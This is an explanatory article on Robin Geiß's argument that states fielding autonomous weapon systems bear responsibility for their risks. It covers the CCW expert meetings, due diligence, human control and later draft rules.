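# Robin Geiß on state responsibility and risk management for autonomous weapon systems

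## Who Robin Geiß is and the law his argument uses

Robin Geiß (also spelled Geiss) is a German international lawyer and the director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. In April 2016, while he was a professor at the University of Glasgow, he told a UN expert meeting that states which field autonomous weapon systems are undertaking a high-risk activity and should bear responsibility when the risk materializes. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though no definition binds all states. Geiß addressed the legal consequences when the use of such a weapon violates international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), for example by killing civilians whom no soldier meant to attack.

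Geiß holds a doctorate from the University of Kiel and a master's degree from New York University. He worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as a legal adviser and as its delegate to the UN Human Rights Council, and held a chair in humanitarian law at the Geneva Academy. From 2013 he taught at Glasgow, where he directed the Centre for International Law and Security. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced his appointment as director of UNIDIR on 5 February 2021, according to the United Nations profile *Robin Geiss* (2021), and he took up the post that April. UNIDIR's staff page, *Robin Geiss*, still listed him as director in September 2026. Under him the institute has set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a permanent global platform for advancing AI governance in that field. He made his 2016 argument as an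 academic, before he joined UNIDIR, and presented it as his own view.

His writing on autonomous weapons begins with a policy study for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. In *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Geiß (2015) urged Germany to seek a binding ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons, arguing that decisions over life and death must stay with a human being. His statement to the UN meeting, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Geiß, 2016), is three pages long and is subtitled "Risk Management and State Responsibility". Also in 2016, Cambridge University Press published *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy*, which he edited with four colleagues. He wrote its closing chapter, on open questions, with Nehal Bhuta and Susanne Beck. In 2017 the German Foreign Office published a volume of statements from the UN meeting, which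 Geiß edited and which includes his own. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare*, Geiß and Lahmann (2018) asked whether rules made for humans suit the conduct of machines at all. He and the lawyer Henning Lahmann also edited the *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2024.

It is hard to judge from outside how much this work has influenced governments. The fullest account is the University of Glasgow's *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a case study the university submitted to a national assessment of the effects of British universities' research. The case study relies largely on letters from people who had worked with Geiß. In one, a senior ICRC lawyer credits him with shifting debates on accountability and risk management "in new directions", above all on due diligence. This is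 the testimony closest to the 2016 argument. Another letter concerns Norway's state pension fund, which barred investment in certain autonomous weapons after he briefed the committee reviewing its ethical guidelines. The briefing dealt with which weapons to prohibit rather than who is responsible for them.

### The 2016 meeting of experts

Geiß spoke at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty has a general framework and five protocols, and its parties could add another protocol on autonomous weapons. However, they decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision, as a disarmament centre in Vienna pointed out (VCDNP, 2018).

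States had discussed autonomous weapons in this setting since 2014, and the meeting of 11 to 15 April 2016 was their third. Representatives of 94 countries and 34 invited experts attended, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016). Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, and her account is openly partisan about what the meeting should have done. The chair, German ambassador Michael Biontino, had asked Geiß to analyse risk management and accountability. Geiß presented his analysis on the afternoon of Wednesday 13 April, in a session scheduled for accountability, transparency and testing in the official programme, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2016).

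Nothing he proposed could become law that week. The mandate, which UNODA reproduces, provided for an informal discussion, a report by the chair in his personal capacity and, if every delegation agreed, recommendations to the treaty's Review Conference in December. Biontino needed four drafts to get his recommendations agreed. In the final text, the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a group of governmental experts to explore options. Even this wording made some delegations nervous. *The International Discussion Continues* (Just Security, 2016), written by two participants, reports that Russia warned it might leave the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion. The Review Conference set up the group and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017).

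### The accountability gap

The session addressed the accountability gap, a concern that opponents of autonomous weapons had raised for some time. In their view, a weapon could cause unlawful harm for which nobody could be held legally responsible. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued this on the day Geiß spoke, and *Laws for LAWS*, a daily report from the meeting, records her reasoning (Acheson, 2016).

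Docherty's argument concerns individuals and relies on the doctrine of command responsibility. A commander is criminally liable for the crimes of subordinates if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. If the subordinate is a robot that behaves in a way nobody could foresee, the commander could not have known in advance, so he did not culpably fail to prevent the crime, and he cannot punish a machine afterwards. Docherty thought that operators, programmers and manufacturers would escape liability too. Neha Jain, a criminal lawyer at the University of Minnesota, added that criminal law ties control to the moment of the act, when a person must be able to carry out the offence or stop it. A human being may have no part in what an autonomous weapon does at that moment.

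Some in the room did not accept this. The British delegation held that the commander who deploys the weapon is responsible for it, as with any other weapon, and Roberta Arnold, a former legal adviser to the Swiss federal prosecutor, argued that a programmer, deployer or operator can answer for its misuse. The two sides were partly talking about different cases. Arnold's reasoning works for a commander who sends a machine into a crowded street knowing that it cannot tell civilians from fighters, but it does little to resolve Docherty's hard case, in which the commander did everything properly and the weapon still attacked the wrong people.

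Geiß starts from that hard case and explains it in general terms. The usual models of accountability rest on some form of control, or on the ability to foresee what will happen. More autonomy in a weapon reduces both, which makes accountability harder to establish in the usual way. He thinks self-driving cars raise the same difficulty, so it is not peculiar to war. He also concedes that the conceptual problems are greater for individual criminal guilt than for state responsibility. Unlike Docherty, he denies that the gap is inevitable, because legal claims can be addressed to parties other than a commander or a programmer.

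### How a state becomes responsible

State responsibility is a state's legal accountability for breaching international law. An internationally wrongful act has two elements. The first is attribution, which means that the law treats someone's conduct as the conduct of the state. The second is breach, which means that the conduct violates an obligation the state has under international law.

Attribution is necessary because a state acts only through people. Soldiers are organs of their state, and what they do in that capacity counts as the state's own conduct. Geiß applies this to robots through the person who deploys them. If a member of the armed forces of State A decides to deploy a robot on a combat mission, everything the robot does on that mission is attributable to State A. The robot needs no legal status for this, and Geiß argues that its autonomy makes no difference as long as humans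 decide on the deployment.

Whether a state has committed a breach depends on what lawyers call primary rules, which set out what a state must or must not do, such as the ban on attacking civilians. The law of state responsibility governs the consequences once a state has broken a primary rule. Some primary rules are broken only if there is fault (intent, recklessness or negligence), and Geiß sees this requirement as his main legal difficulty.

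A state found responsible must end the violation and make reparation, which may mean paying compensation, but nobody goes to prison. Criminal law judges one person's act and state of mind, and punishes that person. Both can apply to the same attack with different results. A court may acquit a commander who could not have known what the weapon would do, while his state still owes compensation to the state whose civilians the weapon killed. Geiß can therefore accept much of what Docherty said about commanders and still deny that there is an accountability gap. But his answer will not satisfy anyone who thinks that unlawful killing requires a guilty individual, and Docherty had based her objection on the principle that an individual should be responsible.

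### Duties before the weapon is used

Geiß also relies on two obligations that apply to states well before any strike. The first is to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body oversees the results. At the 2016 meeting, Germany described a permanent steering group for reviews in its defence ministry, Belgium presented its review commission, and the United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, explained how it thought states should review autonomous functions. Speakers at a campaign event that week said that most countries carry out no reviews. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision,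 welcomed efforts to improve the practice but judged national reviews insufficient for autonomous weapons.

Geiß considers the review a first step. He says that a weapon that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict must not be fielded, but that one that has passed its review may still fail in combat. This is true of any weapon, but he considers the risk higher for autonomous ones, even after thorough testing, because no one can be sure how they will operate on the battlefield.

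The other obligation comes from common Article 1, the first article of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It commits states to respect the Conventions and to ensure respect for them in all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about how far "ensure respect" obliges a state to influence other states and foreign armed groups. Geiß doesn't need to resolve that disagreement, because he is concerned with what a state must do about its own forces and their equipment.

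He reads the article as a source of due diligence obligations. Due diligence is a duty to take the care that a reasonable actor would take in the circumstances, so it concerns effort rather than result. A state that tested its weapon properly, trained the crews and kept watch over the operation has met the duty even if something then goes wrong. Skipping the tests breaches the duty, and that breach can by itself make the state responsible. A claimant would have to show what officials did or neglected to do beforehand, which may be easier than showing what happened inside a complex machine during an attack.

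It is hard to know what reasonable care means for a technology with no settled standards and little practical experience behind it. The University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016), published the week after Geiß's talk, summarizes what he said. He maintained that the legal basis for duties to reduce risk already exists, but that states don't understand what it requires for these weapons. He wanted them to spell out those requirements, with stricter precautions where the danger is greater.

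### Geiß's answer

Geiß argues that a state that benefits from autonomous weapons should bear responsibility when their inherent risks materialize. The state would be responsible both for failing to reduce those risks before deployment and for the weapon's unlawful acts. In his view the weapon itself can never be held responsible, so he rejects any new legal category of "e-persons" or "virtual legal entities" for robots.

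The rejection of legal personality for machines follows from the law of attribution. The soldier who deploys a robot already connects it to the state, so Geiß finds no conceptual barrier to holding a state or an individual accountable for what the robot does. Legal personality would be worth considering if a machine's conduct could not otherwise be attributed to anyone with legal obligations, but here it is unnecessary and might even make matters worse by letting a government blame the robot instead.

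States later took a similar position on this point. In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed a set of guiding principles, summarised in Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*. One principle is that human beings must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out holding a robot legally responsible, but leaves open when the deploying state must pay for a strike that nobody intended.

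## Deciding whether an autonomous weapon may be fielded

Few people dispute the basic test in Geiß's 2016 statement, that a state may not field an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Compliance mostly depends on three rules about attacks. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The third rule requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

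A weapon that could never meet these rules is already illegal, so states don't need a new treaty to ban it. Most of the argument concerns weapons that can comply in some places but not in others. An Article 36 review can account for this by approving a system for use on the open sea but not in a city. Geiß wants further duties to reduce risk even after a system has passed review. Human soldiers also misidentify targets, and he doesn't say how often a weapon may do so before it counts as unable to comply.

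### Between a ban and acceptance of the risk

Geiß argued at the 2016 meeting that two opposing views on the risks of autonomous weapons both "go too far". Some people wanted to ban the weapons because of the risks that remain even after testing, while others thought that whatever risk remains after a weapons review is generally acceptable.

According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics mainly object that computers lack the human-level judgement needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Critics add that some of these weapons are too unpredictable for general use. In *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* (2016), written for the Review Conference that December, Human Rights Watch argued for prohibiting weapons that operate without meaningful human control over each individual attack. It wanted the ban in place before such weapons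 came into use.

Geiß accepts much of the critics' factual case and speaks of "predictable unpredictability". But he calls deployment a high-risk activity "at least in certain deployment scenarios", so other uses may be less dangerous. A robot working in a fixed area with no people poses little danger, and a ban based on risk would stop that use too. Such a ban also becomes harder to defend as the machines improve.

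*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that a broad definition of autonomous weapons covers weapons that armed forces already have, including missiles that home in on radar, automatic defences against incoming fire, and many munitions that circle an area until they find a target. Governments are unlikely to give all of these up.

Geiß argues that autonomous weapons remain less predictable in combat than other weapons, even after thorough testing. The opposite view treats them like any other weapon, since every weapon can malfunction. Geiß's argument is plausible, but he offers no accident figures and presents the higher risk as a concern that people have. He also doesn't say how much remaining risk would be too much.

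### The limit on decisions over life and death

Geiß also had reasons besides risk for keeping a weapon out of service. In his 2015 study, he held that international law and ethics both bar states from delegating "critical decisions" to completely autonomous systems. He defined these as decisions that affect important legal interests, such as the right to life and the right to physical integrity. Where someone's life is at stake, he wrote, a person must always have the "final decision and control".

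Geiß concluded that Germany should press for the highest possible degree of human control over critical decisions and for a binding international ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons, working within the CCW and, if necessary, outside it. He thought no completely autonomous weapon existed yet, so the ban would have been preventive.

Geiß repeated the limit at NATO headquarters in Brussels on 18 April 2016, days after his talk in Geneva. In remarks quoted by the University of Glasgow School of Law, he said that critical decisions "should not" be delegated to fully autonomous systems, where the study has "may not", and that decisions over life and death must be subject to human control. He left out the words "final decision", and the quoted passage contains no call for a ban. A "final decision" suggests that a person approves each attack, whereas "control" could mean that someone watches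 the machine and can stop it, though it would be a mistake to read too much into the wording of a short speech.

Geiß and Lahmann (2024), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, set out four classes of control that make this difference easier to see:

- Under direct control, a person operates the system constantly, on site or remotely.
- Under shared control, the system performs some functions alone and needs a person for others. An armed drone may fly and navigate by itself but be unable to attack a target until its operator acts.
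- Under supervisory control, the system can do the whole task alone while an operator monitors it and can take over. This suits places where communication is slow, such as under the sea or in space.
- A fully autonomous system works with no person involved. Geiß and Lahmann describe this as still rare in robotics, though common in purely virtual settings such as online marketplaces.

Weapons under direct or shared control clearly respect the 2015 limit as long as a person decides on each attack, and fully autonomous lethal weapons clearly break it. Supervisory control is harder to judge because the operator can intervene, but the machine attacks if he does nothing, so it is doubtful whether he has made the final decision. Slow communication adds to the problem because it is a reason for choosing supervisory control but also makes intervening harder. Geiß and Lahmann say that AI should extend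 people's ability to decide "without hampering or replacing it", but this aim is too general to show a weapons reviewer which systems meet the limit.

In their 2018 chapter, Geiß and Lahmann ask whether humanitarian law, which was conceived for humans, suits the conduct of machines at all. The rule of proportionality, for example, requires someone to weigh expected civilian deaths against a military advantage. If the machine picks the target, the commander must do the weighing earlier and with less information, or nobody does it. According to the University of Glasgow, the chapter's main findings included a lack of clarity about how states should test autonomous weapons under Article 36, how they should regulate the interaction between people and machines in view of human dignity, and what meaningful human control requires. Unclear law is a good reason to write new rules, but it gives less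 support to the claim that existing law forbids states to delegate these decisions.

The ethical reasons usually concern dignity, the idea that letting a machine decide whether a person dies wrongs that person, even if the target is lawful. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, explain why supporters of a ban might prefer this argument. The objection that the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants no longer applies once they can, but the dignity argument holds however accurate they become.

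But the concept of dignity is contested. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises opponents to combine several types of objection. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, a 2024 article, raises the possibility that precise weapons which kill at once might spare people a prolonged and degrading death. But a quicker death would not change who decides that a person will die, which is what the objection from dignity concerns.

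### Whether the two positions fit together

Within a week, Geiß told an audience in Geneva that a ban on autonomous weapons goes too far and an audience at NATO that fully autonomous systems should not take decisions over life and death. His reasons offer one way to reconcile these statements. He rejected a ban that people wanted because of the risks, while the limit he defended doesn't depend on risk and would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. On this reading, he would prohibit full autonomy over life and death on grounds of dignity and use risk management for the rest. In a 2023 passage that Geiß and Lahmann quote, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a similar division, with a ban on lethal systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulation of all others.

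There is little evidence that Geiß based the ban on dignity. He doesn't mention dignity in the Geneva statement, and the summary of the 2015 study refers only to legal and ethical reasons. Dignity is a keyword of his chapter with Lahmann, though, and the University of Glasgow credits his work, above all the 2015 study, with making dignity a central concern of German policy.

When Geiß said in Geneva that deploying these weapons is "not (per se) unlawful", he was describing existing law, whereas in 2015 he was recommending a new treaty, so the two views are consistent. However, he also gave legal reasons for the limit. If international law already prevented states from delegating decisions over life and death, deploying a fully autonomous lethal weapon would be unlawful even without a new treaty.

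An example in the Geneva statement is harder to reconcile with the rest of his position. A commander fields a thoroughly tested weapon, which operates autonomously on a complex battlefield and unexpectedly violates the law. Geiß uses the case to discuss who is responsible afterwards, and doesn't object that the commander should never have left the decision to the machine. He may have thought that the decision to deploy the weapon was enough human control, or he may simply have kept to the subject the chair had given him. If deployment is enough, a ban would cover hardly anything, because people decide to launch almost every weapon. If a person must approve each attack, the ban would cover nearly all autonomous weapons aimed at people, and risk management would mainly concern weapons aimed at objects, such as incoming missiles. In both the statement and the NATO remarks, Geiß leaves open how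 much control is enough.

### The argument that existing law already forbids these weapons

*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) takes a stricter view of existing law than Geiß does. The two Israeli lawyers published it in the volume Geiß co-edited, and Eliav Lieblich presented the argument at the same UN meeting that Geiß addressed. Lieblich's presentation, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016), begins with what he finds unsatisfying in the usual debate. He argues that claims about how well the weapons will perform depend on guesses about future technology. People who object on principle, he says, must accept that more civilians may die merely to keep machines out of the decision, and they don't explain why ideas such as due process apply in war.

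His own answer comes from administrative law, which governs how officials use public power. He argues that most modern wars pit a state's advanced military against armed groups in weak or failing states. The attacking state decides the fate of individual civilians, so it exercises executive power over them and owes them some of the duties that officials owe. One of these is to consider each case on its merits. Officials may not bind themselves in advance to a rule too rigid to allow this, because each person deserves individual consideration and nobody can foresee every situation.

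Lieblich finds a similar duty in Additional Protocol I, which requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. He reads this as a duty to exercise discretion until the last moment before firing. An autonomous weapon follows an algorithm that people fixed beforehand, and it cannot reflect on its own reasoning. Using it therefore binds the state's discretion in advance. Lieblich considers this unlawful even if the weapon performs well in a particular attack.

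Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers who support wider use, answer this objection in a 2013 article that Lieblich discusses. They argue that people do exercise discretion, but earlier, when programmers write the software and when a commander chooses to deploy the weapon. They also argue that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if every possible use would be unlawful, and that an autonomous weapon might operate in a desert or at sea where only combatants are present.

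Lieblich replies that a commander can rarely predict what such a weapon will do. A weapon he could predict exactly would be too simple to apply humanitarian law, and one he could adjust up to the last minute might not be autonomous. Even where no civilians are present, someone must notice when an enemy soldier is wounded or surrendering, because attacking him would then be illegal. Lieblich adds that battlefields without civilians are rare in modern war.

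Artillery raises a similar problem, because a gunner cannot recall a shell. Lieblich answers that a shell lands almost at once, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate for long periods while circumstances change. This distinction is sensible, but it makes operating time decisive, and an autonomous missile that selects its target within seconds of launch looks more like the shell. Limiting how long a weapon may operate might then remove much of the problem without a ban.

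Lieblich's argument is stronger as a proposal than as a description of existing law. He concedes that humanitarian law does not refer directly to administrative law, and that the traditional rule lets armies attack enemy combatants because of their status alone. Soldiers under orders don't weigh every case afresh either. His conclusion holds only while machines lack true discretion, so it depends on technology more than he would like. Still, the argument gives a detailed legal reason for the limit Geiß set out in 2015, and it would apply without a new treaty.

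In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) grants for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might cause less harm to civilians than weapons operated by people. Shany objects that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require anyone to carry them out. A soldier can hold fire out of mercy when the law would allow shooting, and this capacity to do more than the law demands helps restrain war. Soldiers also break the law out of fear or cruelty, so the argument needs a reason to think that mercy outweighs this. But it does explain why a weapon could pass a perfect legal review and still lack a restraint that soldiers can provide.

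### Influence on Germany and the Norwegian pension fund

The evidence that governments took up Geiß's views on human control comes mainly from the University of Glasgow, which had an interest in showing that its research mattered. In its submission, the university calls his work "instrumental" in shaping German policy. A former deputy head of arms control at the German Foreign Office makes a weaker claim in the supporting letter, writing that Geiß "contributed to informing government policy" on aspects of a regulatory framework in the 2018 coalition treaty. Geiß also briefed officials and advised a task force of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens. The task force's report, *Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, recommends keeping meaningful human control and cites his research twice.

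According to the Glasgow submission, Germany moved towards a ban step by step rather than simply adopting the 2015 recommendation, because it wanted the countries developing the weapons to join it. In November 2017 Germany and France stated that humans should make the ultimate decisions about lethal force. In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow, researchers at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, were still urging the government to define "human control" if it was serious about outlawing the weapons. Geiß may have helped to put the term into German policy, but its meaning remained open.

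The link is more direct in Norway, where Geiß briefed the committee that the government set up in 2019 to review the ethical guidelines of its trillion-dollar pension fund. He discussed the criteria for deciding which autonomous weapons to prohibit. A member of the fund's Council on Ethics wrote in a letter that Geiß's research and briefing had "heavily informed" the definition in the revised guidelines. The council planned to look for companies developing such weapons and ask them to stop, and the fund would exclude those that refused. The letter is better evidence than the general claims about Germany because it is first-hand testimony about a specific text, although it too became public through Glasgow's submission.

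## Setting precautions that match the risk

After a weapon passes legal review, the state that fields it must still manage the remaining risks. Geiß argued in 2016 that nobody yet fully understands autonomous weapons, especially on complex battlefields, and that a state that takes up this high-risk activity for strategic gain should first do what it can to prevent harm.

### Predictable unpredictability

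Geiß calls the problem "predictable unpredictability". An invented example shows how errors can be predictable overall even when no single error is. Suppose that a weapon misidentifies its target in 1% of engagements, and that an army uses it in 200 independent engagements. The army should expect two errors (200 × 0.01), and the chance of at least one is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The defence ministry that bought the weapon can therefore be fairly sure that it will hit some wrong targets, even though each commander who orders an attack has a 99% chance of hitting the right one.

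This helps explain why Geiß focuses on the state rather than the commander. The commander may be blameless, but the government can know the overall rate. It also decides how many of the weapons to buy, where to use them and what safeguards to install.

Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% still leaves a 63% chance of at least one error in 200 engagements. Stopping the weapon after ten engagements, with the error rate still at 1%, cuts the chance to about 10% per mission. But twenty such missions carry the same total risk as one mission of 200 engagements, so the cap helps only if someone checks the results between missions and is willing to withdraw the weapon.

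Real errors may not be independent. Every copy of a weapon runs the same software, so fog or an unfamiliar type of vehicle could cause errors in all of them at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one operation in fifty meets such conditions, and that the weapon then misidentifies 100 of its 200 targets but otherwise makes no mistakes. The average is still two errors per operation, but 49 operations out of 50 have none, so a test programme of twenty operations has a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. Geiß's remark that the technology is not yet fully understood fits this case better, because here the state doesn't know the error rate either.

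### The legal basis for the duty

Geiß suggests common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions as one possible basis for a duty to take precautions. Whatever the article requires abroad, there is no serious doubt that it applies to a state's own forces, since a government can keep its promise to respect the Conventions only through the conduct of its soldiers and officials.

It is less obvious which rules the promise covers. The Geneva Conventions mainly protect people such as the wounded, prisoners and civilians under occupation. Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, which contains the same promise in its first article, but neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party to it. For those two states, a duty to ensure respect for the rules on attacks has to come largely from customary law, which is unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding. Geiß refers to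 custom as well as the article. A government resisting his argument would probably dispute what custom requires, rather than whether the article applies to its own army.

Additional Protocol I also has a more specific rule on feasible precautions in attack, but it mostly concerns the people who plan and carry out a particular attack. Common Article 1 applies in all circumstances, so it can cover how a ministry tests a weapon and trains its crews years before anyone fires it. This breadth makes the article useful to Geiß, although it gives a ministry almost no guidance.

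### Stricter duties for greater danger

Geiß's general rule is that the higher the risk, the stricter the duty to reduce it. How strict it is depends on the deployment scenario, the range of tasks the weapon performs and its specific features. He considers the duty rather light for a robot working in a predetermined area without people, and very strict for one in a complex, fast-changing city.

Geiß doesn't list the weapon features that affect risk. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, cites his statement as an example of treating regulation as risk management and names several such features. They include the type and quantity of explosive a weapon carries, its range, how long it operates, and whether it can learn on the battlefield, which may improve its performance but makes it harder to predict. Risk also depends on where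 the weapon is used, so a small warhead may be dangerous in a market while a large one may be acceptable over the open sea. Geiß offers no method for combining his variables.

Geiß names three kinds of measure: automatic deactivation, real-time monitoring and conservative programming. An imaginary armed drone that searches for and attacks the enemy's uncrewed supply vehicles can illustrate what these measures would do. An army uses it first over empty desert and then over a city, where the same vehicles share the streets with delivery vans.

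Automatic deactivation would switch the drone off when it crosses a boundary, exceeds a time limit or loses contact with its base. In the desert this removes most of the danger, because any people are outside the boundary. In the city people are inside it, so the boundary only confines the danger to certain districts and the time limit only shortens it. The mechanism can also fail. For example, if the enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, the drone may fly far outside the boundary while its computer calculates that it is still inside. An armed drone that shuts down over a city could also come down where it endangers people.

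With real-time monitoring, an operator watches the drone's camera feed and can call off an attack. Over the desert, one person might notice a herder's truck in time. In the city, the operator has far more to watch and perhaps only seconds to decide, and buildings or jamming may interrupt the link. An operator who has seen the drone choose correctly 99 times may also stop questioning it, which is known as automation bias.

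Geiß gives "shoot second" and "double-check" as examples of conservative programming. A weapon that shoots second holds its fire until someone attacks it, which is an acceptable risk for a machine because it has no crew to protect. This rule might suit a robot guarding a base, but in a city the robot could mistake celebratory gunfire for an attack. The rule would also make the drone useless against supply vehicles, which don't shoot.

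Double-checking suits the drone better. If it attacks only when two independent checks agree, and each is wrong 1% of the time, both will be wrong in one engagement out of 10,000. The chance of at least one error in 200 engagements then falls from 87% to about 2%. But two programs that use the same camera and were trained on the same pictures will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check would add little.

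A reliable boundary and a timer may be all that reasonable care requires in the desert, but in the city even all three measures together leave a risk that the army would struggle to estimate. Geiß doesn't say what happens if no available measure is good enough. Presumably the army must not use the drone in such a place, so his graded rule would in effect ban the most dangerous uses, even though he opposed a general ban.

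### Filling the "empty shells"

Geiß warned that due diligence duties remain "empty shells" unless states specify what they require. Judges can usually work out what reasonable care means from established practice, but armed forces keep much of what they learn about autonomous weapons secret. It is unclear whether a reasonable army would accept a 1% error rate in the imaginary drone or insist on 0.1%, or how many test flights over a mock city it would run first.

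Blanchard and colleagues propose a method for answering such questions, adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They draw on earlier work by Nehal Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos to compare the risks of autonomous weapons with climate risk, since both depend heavily on context and on many interacting factors. An assessor looks at the source of danger, who and what it could reach, how vulnerable they are, and the measures available in response. Geiß's three measures are among these responses. Blanchard and colleagues add others that an army could not carry out alone, such as outside audits, certification and compulsory reporting.

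The assessor then places the weapon in a grid according to how severe and how likely the harm would be, and reads off a rating from negligible to extreme. Blanchard and colleagues adjust the rating for how much the assessor knows. A low probability of error based on weak evidence may deserve the same rating as a higher probability based on strong evidence. This adjustment makes sense in the fog example, where a clean test record is weak evidence of what will happen in bad weather.

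But the grid also shows how much depends on where someone draws the lines. In the illustrative version, serious harm with a likelihood of up to 20% counts as negligible. The drone that stops after ten engagements, with its 10% chance of hitting a wrong target, could fall into that box, and people living in the city would probably object. Blanchard and colleagues offer the grid only as a starting point, and they add a second step that takes account of how much risk a community is willing to accept. For this they borrow a formula from legal theory:

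(I × W₁) ÷ (C × W₂)

Here, I is the degree to which the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, C is the importance of the military interest in the particular case, and W₁ and W₂ are the general weights the community gives the principle and the interest. A high result favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers into the formula, partly because there is no consensus on how risky these weapons are.

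The larger difficulty is deciding which community should set the threshold. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that a global community is hard to define, harder than one within a single country. Those with a stake include armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organizations, whose interests differ. An army that gains from a drone has little to fear from its errors and usually doesn't have to consult the people under its flight path. Blanchard and colleagues still favour risk-based regulation and would let a forum with many kinds of participants set the thresholds, but no such forum has the authority to impose them.

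This objection weakens Geiß's diagnosis that the main problem is a lack of clarity. Engineers and lawyers can clarify how an army should test a weapon, but states must make a political judgment about how much danger to civilians is tolerable. They may understand the question and still disagree on the answer.

In March 2026, UNIDIR, which Geiß now directs, previewed a field manual on applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, according to UNODA's events page. The manual includes realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide a state's legal analysis. UNIDIR also ran four workshops on such scenarios for delegates at the session that began on 31 August. Scenarios suit a graded duty well because the care it requires depends on the setting, but guiding questions leave each state to supply its own answers.

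### What states have accepted since 2016

States soon adopted the language of risk management. One of the guiding principles that the CCW parties endorsed in 2019, which Blanchard and colleagues quote, is that states should assess and reduce the risks of new weapons technology at every stage, from design to use in the field. Like Geiß, the parties wanted precautions to begin well before use. But the principle doesn't specify any measures or require greater care when the danger is greater.

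Geiß may have had some influence on this change. In the letter quoted by the University of Glasgow, the ICRC lawyer who credited him with moving the debate towards due diligence also wrote that his research had "informed the development of our ICRC positions". He met senior ICRC officials many times between 2013 and 2020. But the ICRC's 2021 position is stricter than his. The ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whereas Geiß would allow some unpredictable weapons under strict precautions.

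The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) later discussed measures in much more detail. Its chair recalled in a United Nations transcript that he proposed a draft text in 2024, and the group revised it over the next two years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December 2025, contains several provisions close to what Geiß had requested. Under these provisions, states should make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in good time or that it disables itself. They should limit its types of targets, where and how long it operates, and how many engagements it can undertake on its own. They should also test it, including through realistic simulations, and train the people who use it.

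Most of these provisions use the word "should". The draft outright prohibits weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and uses whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. The closest thing to Geiß's graded rule is the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which suggests that using a weapon in a city requires more control than using it in a desert but does not specify how much more.

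The draft's wording on responsibility is also narrower than Geiß's proposal. Under the draft, states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about the weapons, in accordance with existing law. Geiß wanted the state to be responsible whenever the risks of the technology materialize, which would include some strikes that follow from careful decisions. The draft requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, which could produce evidence of what went wrong, but the state whose weapon caused the harm would be investigating itself.

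By July 2026 the group had strengthened some precautions and dropped others. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed that month's draft requirements for testing in realistic and variable conditions and for adequate predictability and reliability. But it wanted the group to restore a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It argued that these carry a much lower risk of error because they rarely lose their military character. A civilian bus that has carried soldiers, by contrast, may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

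The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Geo News, 2026). Other journalists focused on what the group had given up to reach agreement. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, reported that the text weakened control over the weapons, and the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control and protection had disappeared. The earlier drafts are therefore better evidence of which precautions states were prepared to discuss than of which they accepted.

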